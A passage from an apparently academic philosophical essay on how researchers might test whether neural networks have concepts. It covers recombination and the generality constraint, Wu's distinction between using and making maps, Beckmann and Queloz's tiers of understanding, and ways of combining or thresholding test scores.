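A network could pass internal versions of the tests and still be unable to recombine its concepts. For example, a network might answer 20 fixed questions about any animal in a photograph. It could have an accurate skunk direction that is about skunks because of its training history, and replacing that direction with the badger direction could change the appropriate answers. Several of the questions could be about causes, such as what would happen to the animal's stripes if someone dyed its fur, and the network could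 answer those correctly too. But it might still be unable to represent that no skunks live nearby, or that the dog would leave if the skunk sprayed.

This network violates Evans's generality constraint, and Boge would probably call its skunk direction a functional concept proxy. If having a concept requires meeting the constraint, the three tests aren't jointly sufficient. Requiring a concept's causal role to include free recombination would avoid this result, but the causal test would then contain most of what people disagree about and be much harder to run.

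How the recombination happens also matters. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp distinguishes a weak way of satisfying the constraint from a stronger one. An animal that can represent green fruit and blue insects may also be able to represent blue fruit, but only while it is looking at some. A more capable thinker can think of blue fruit when there is none around and use the thought to decide where to search. If researchers only give a network descriptions of new combinations, they are testing whether it satisfies the constraint in the weak way.

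Results on recombination are mixed. Millière and Buckner report that standard transformers trained on artificial languages were almost perfect at putting known words into familiar grammatical structures, but failed almost completely when the test required new structures, such as more deeply nested phrases. Later researchers traced some of these failures to accidental patterns in the test materials, and performance improved when those patterns were removed. A failure to recombine may therefore reflect a flaw in the test, just as a failure to sort daxes may reflect poor eyesight.

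Other networks pass only within their training domain. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (Wu, 2026) discusses a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and learned a general procedure that also worked for the rest. Researchers removed parts of this procedure and confirmed that the network relied on it.

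This network can't add 114 to anything, or work out what time it will be five hours after ten o'clock. We could say that it lacks the concept ADDITION, or that it has a narrower concept, ADDITION MODULO 113. The second seems better, because the network handles thousands of new cases correctly for a reason we understand. If so, its limits are evidence about which concept it has.

Othello-GPT is harder to describe in this way. Beckmann and Queloz report that in the last few moves the network seems to rely less on its representation of the board, possibly because simpler rules work when few empty squares are left. It would be more natural to say that the network has a representation it doesn't always use than that it has a concept of an occupied square until the end of the game and then loses it. People also use shortcuts when they have a concept they could use instead.

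### Using a map and making one

A system may apply one concept perfectly and still be unable to learn another. Wu illustrates this with a network of six places, which has fifteen possible connections between pairs of places. Two systems store the same accurate map and use the same search procedure. Both can find the shortest route between any two places, including routes that no one has asked about before.

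Researchers then tell each system which of the fifteen possible connections exist in a different environment with the same six places. One system builds a new map from these reports, and the other keeps its old one. Before the reports arrived, both systems would have given the same answer to every possible question about the original map, so no test of how well they use that map could have revealed that only one of them can build a new one.

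Wu's second example involves rules for classifying devices. Each device has or lacks a trigger, a gate, a shield and a charge, so there are sixteen kinds. A category follows one of six possible rules, such as "trigger and charge" or "charge and no shield". One system can work out the rule from six well-chosen examples and then classify the other ten kinds correctly. Another system can learn a new category if someone states the rule, whichever of the six it is, but can't find the rule from examples.

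Wu uses these cases and two others to develop a table of what researchers may attribute to a system, given what they have established.

| What researchers have established | What they may attribute | What needs further support |
|---|---|---|
| The system uses a state that tracks something across different presentations | Recognising that thing across those presentations | Learning to distinguish new things from fresh evidence |
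| The system applies a rule or structure, and researchers know when it gives correct answers | Classifying and inferring throughout that domain, including in untested cases | Discovering or reconstructing the rule or structure |
| The system repeatedly learns from complete descriptions | Learning from such descriptions and applying the result | Learning from examples without a description |
| The system repeatedly learns from observations that identify the right answer | Learning from such observations within the same family of cases | Choosing informative observations and investigating independently |
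| The system keeps and reuses what it learned after certain interruptions | Remembering under those conditions | Remembering for longer or in other conditions |

The rows describe separate abilities, not levels of intelligence. One system might keep a map for years without being able to make one, while another might make maps but lose them whenever its memory resets. Wu puts the Golden Gate Bridge feature in the row for tracking and the procedure for addition modulo 113 in the row for applying a rule. A chatbot that reads the complete rules of an unfamiliar game and then follows them has learned from a description, but it might not have been able to work out the rules by watching people play.

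Wu's argument is about what researchers may attribute to a system, and it doesn't settle what it is to have a concept. A person whose brain injury prevents her from learning anything new still has the concepts she had before, so the ability to acquire more concepts doesn't seem necessary for having one. That ability may still be good evidence of having concepts. Allen's conditions for attributing concepts to animals include learning to discriminate better, and an animal that did this would have shown more than the ability to apply a fixed rule.

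Wu doesn't claim that any real network resembles the system that keeps its old map. Someone who knows how a network learned its first map might reasonably infer that it could learn a second. But how well it uses the first map wouldn't support that inference, since the two systems use theirs equally well.

### What else might be needed

Beckmann and Queloz give the most detailed case for crediting language models with a kind of conceptual understanding. They hold that to understand something is to grasp how its parts or aspects are connected. On their view, a model does this in a basic way when it has a feature that links many presentations of one thing. For example, researchers found a feature for eyes that responds to descriptions in several languages, to the colon in a typed smiley face, and to computer code that draws an eye. Beckmann and Queloz place this conceptual understanding at the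 lowest of three tiers. The second tier is knowledge of particular facts, which connects features to one another, and the third is a grasp of principles that unify many facts.

This framework allows for partial success. A model may use a general principle for one task and a crude statistical shortcut for another, so Beckmann and Queloz recommend asking which mechanism performs a given task instead of how much language models understand in general. They also argue that features can meet the requirement that a concept can be used correctly or incorrectly, either because people can assess the model's output or because training gives its states functions.

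Beckmann and Queloz make a stronger case for recognition and causal role than for the ability to form thoughts. A description of the Matterhorn may activate features for "tall", "symmetric" and "peak" together, but this doesn't show that the model represents the peak, rather than something beside it, as tall. As Chalmers noted about KILL and HUMANS, a list of active concepts doesn't determine a thought. Someone who follows Evans could accept everything they say about the Golden Gate Bridge feature and still want evidence of how the model combines it with other features.

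Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think that researchers should not start by looking for beliefs, desires and intentions inside language models. Their example is the difference between belief and acceptance. To accept something is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer might accept that her client is innocent while preparing the defence, even if she doesn't believe it. Acceptance changes with what is at stake, whereas belief should respond to evidence and stay much the same across situations. If a probe detects a state for "true", researchers may be unable to tell from the probe whether that state is belief or acceptance.

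Friedman and Duede recommend starting with behaviour in many different settings, then examining the network's internals to find what produces it. For a chatbot, researchers might vary its instructions, the wording of the request, the tools it can use or how much of the conversation it can see. Friedman and Duede support this with a case from neuroscience. Certain fish sense their surroundings with electric fields and adjust their signals to avoid interfering with one another. Scientists studied this response by applying signals to the whole fish. They realised that prey produce much narrower signals only after observing the fish hunt, which led them to discover a filtering mechanism they had missed.

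Friedman and Duede don't discuss concepts as such, but a similar problem arises for SKUNK. Suppose a user insists on calling badgers skunks, and the model's skunk direction becomes active whenever the user mentions a badger. The direction might be about skunks, in which case the model now falsely believes that the badgers are skunks, or it might be about whatever the user calls a skunk. Researchers would need more than one prompt to tell which. They could start a new conversation, offer evidence that the user is wrong, or ask the model to warn someone else about the animal. But Block's machine would do well in all these settings, so behaviour can't replace evidence about how a system works, and Friedman and Duede don't suggest that it should.

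On the philosopher Patrick Butlin's view, a machine can share a concept with us while performing rather badly on the three tests. He holds that to have a concept such as SKIN, a machine must be able to represent skin and combine that representation systematically with others. A chatbot that diagnoses diseases has a reason to represent skin, because its job depends on the state of people's skin. Language then lets it share our concept, as Putnam shared ELM with botanists. If the chatbot calls a pen mark a tattoo and a patient corrects it, the chatbot should change how it uses the word. This deference helps make its concept the same as the patient's.

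A text-only chatbot has never felt a headache or seen anything red, which may be a reason to doubt that it has those concepts. Butlin replies that people can share concepts despite differences in experience. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, surely understood the word "red". But Keller had other senses and a text-only chatbot has none, which weakens the comparison.

Butlin contrasted such chatbots with GPT-3, which he thought could represent only words because its function was to continue text. The contrast is less clear for current chatbots, since most are language models fine-tuned in a way that, according to Coelho Mollo and Millière, can give their states functions that concern the world. If Butlin is right about deference, a system can have a concept without high scores for discriminability and causal content, whether or not passing all three tests is sufficient for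 having one.

### One word for several things

Human concepts have many properties that might not be essential to having a concept. *Distinctively Human*, Sarah Fisher's commentary on Shea's work, argues that language models fail a test of "plug-and-playability", because they process only the form of language and lack the special-purpose systems that human concepts connect to. These systems let someone use the concept SKUNK to imagine what a skunk would look like as it turned around.

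Shea agrees that the difference is deep but doesn't think it settles whether language models have concepts. He treats "concept" as a theoretical term that we can define in several ways. A demanding definition could require working memory, control of attention and the ability to monitor one's own thinking. A less demanding one could require only the ability to combine representations freely, and young children, some other animals and some computer systems would probably meet it. Shea recommends specifying which properties we mean and what they explain. A system that met only the less demanding definition might lack the powerful kinds of inference that the additional abilities explain in people.

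He also begins with examples rather than a definition. He picks out the parts of thoughts that people seem to recombine when they deliberate, and investigates what these have in common. If it turned out that people can't recombine them freely, he would conclude that we had been wrong about concepts, not that people have none. So even the generality constraint is an empirical claim that could be wrong. This method is harder to apply to networks because we don't agree on any clear examples.

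Edouard Machery goes further than Shea. As Pino and Aguilera (2018) explain in *Machery's alternative to concepts and the problem of content*, he thinks that what psychologists call concepts are three kinds of knowledge that people use in different processes, and he recommends that scientists stop using the word "concept". On this view, we could test a network separately for its summary of typical skunks, its memories of particular skunks and its beliefs about what causes their stripes, and there would then be nothing further to discover about whether it had the concept SKUNK.

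Pino and Aguilera challenge Machery's proposal. One difficulty is explaining what makes all three bodies of knowledge about the same animals, skunks. Shea's single representation, which gives access to all three, could explain this. In the chapter *Concepts*, Khalidi (2023) argues that concepts are a real kind and that much of the research on them concerns different levels of explanation. If so, results that seem to be about different things may describe the same thing in different ways.

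Networks may make it harder to put off choosing between these views. The abstract of *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), a talk on testing AI systems, says that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence. When a child sorts animals well, we can usually assume that she can also wonder and draw conclusions about them. If these abilities occur separately in networks, "it has the concept" could be true in one sense and false in another, and researchers would have to say which sense they mean.

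### What each test keeps and drops

Carnap's standards for explication help explain why none of the tests can replace the ordinary notion of having a concept. Each test measures something we normally expect of a person who has a concept, but misses other things we expect or excludes people who clearly have the concept.

| Test | What it keeps of the ordinary notion | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
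| Discriminability | Someone with a concept can usually recognise instances | The difference between sorting by being a dog and sorting by barking; people like Putnam, who have ELM but can't identify elms |
| Intentional structure | Concepts apply to things, can apply wrongly and present things in a particular way | Much of its exactness, because theories disagree about what a state is about |
| Causal role | Concepts help to explain what someone thinks and does | The difference between a concept and a simpler state, unless the test covers many uses |
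| Causal content | Concepts help people explain and predict | Concepts such as EVEN NUMBER, and people who know little about causes |

Discriminability is the simplest and most exact of the three tests, but also the easiest to pass for the wrong reason. Mutual information makes aboutness equally exact, but it favours contents that a state can never misrepresent, and so loses the possibility of misrepresentation that made aboutness worth testing.

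Causal role is probably the most fruitful, at least for networks, because researchers can use it to predict which answers will change after an intervention and whether a network will handle new cases. But its exactness depends on which alignment maps they allow. Causal content is fruitful mainly for explaining how people categorise things like animals and diseases, so a theory of categorisation might reasonably give it more weight than a theory of reference would.

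### Thresholds and degrees

Nearly all these measures come in degrees, so a researcher who wants a yes-or-no verdict has to choose a threshold for each and a way to combine the tests. Suppose we score a state from 0 to 1 on each test and take the average. The disconnected skunk unit might get 1 for discriminability, 1 for aboutness on an informational theory, and 0 for causal structure. Its average would be 0.67, the same as that of a state that scored 0.67 on every test, even though the unit plays no part in the network's processing.

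Taking the lowest score instead would correctly give the disconnected unit 0. But it would also give Putnam a very low score for ELM if the test required him to tell elms from beeches. No simple formula gives a sensible result in both cases, because lacking a causal role is a more serious failure than being unable to recognise trees.

Carnap's example of warmth suggests using a comparison, like "warmer than", instead of a score. We could say that network A comes closer to having SKUNK than network B if A does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. This would leave many pairs of networks unranked, for example if A were better at recognising skunks and B better at predicting what skunks do. That seems acceptable, since people who care about different uses of concepts would rank such pairs differently.

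This comparison doesn't need a threshold, but it may not measure concept possession. In Shea's example, a zoologist and a six-year-old both have the concept SKUNK, but the zoologist would score higher on nearly every test for it. The tests would therefore mostly compare their conceptions of skunks. A threshold for possession would then matter only at very low scores, where it is unclear whether a system has a single reusable representation of skunks.
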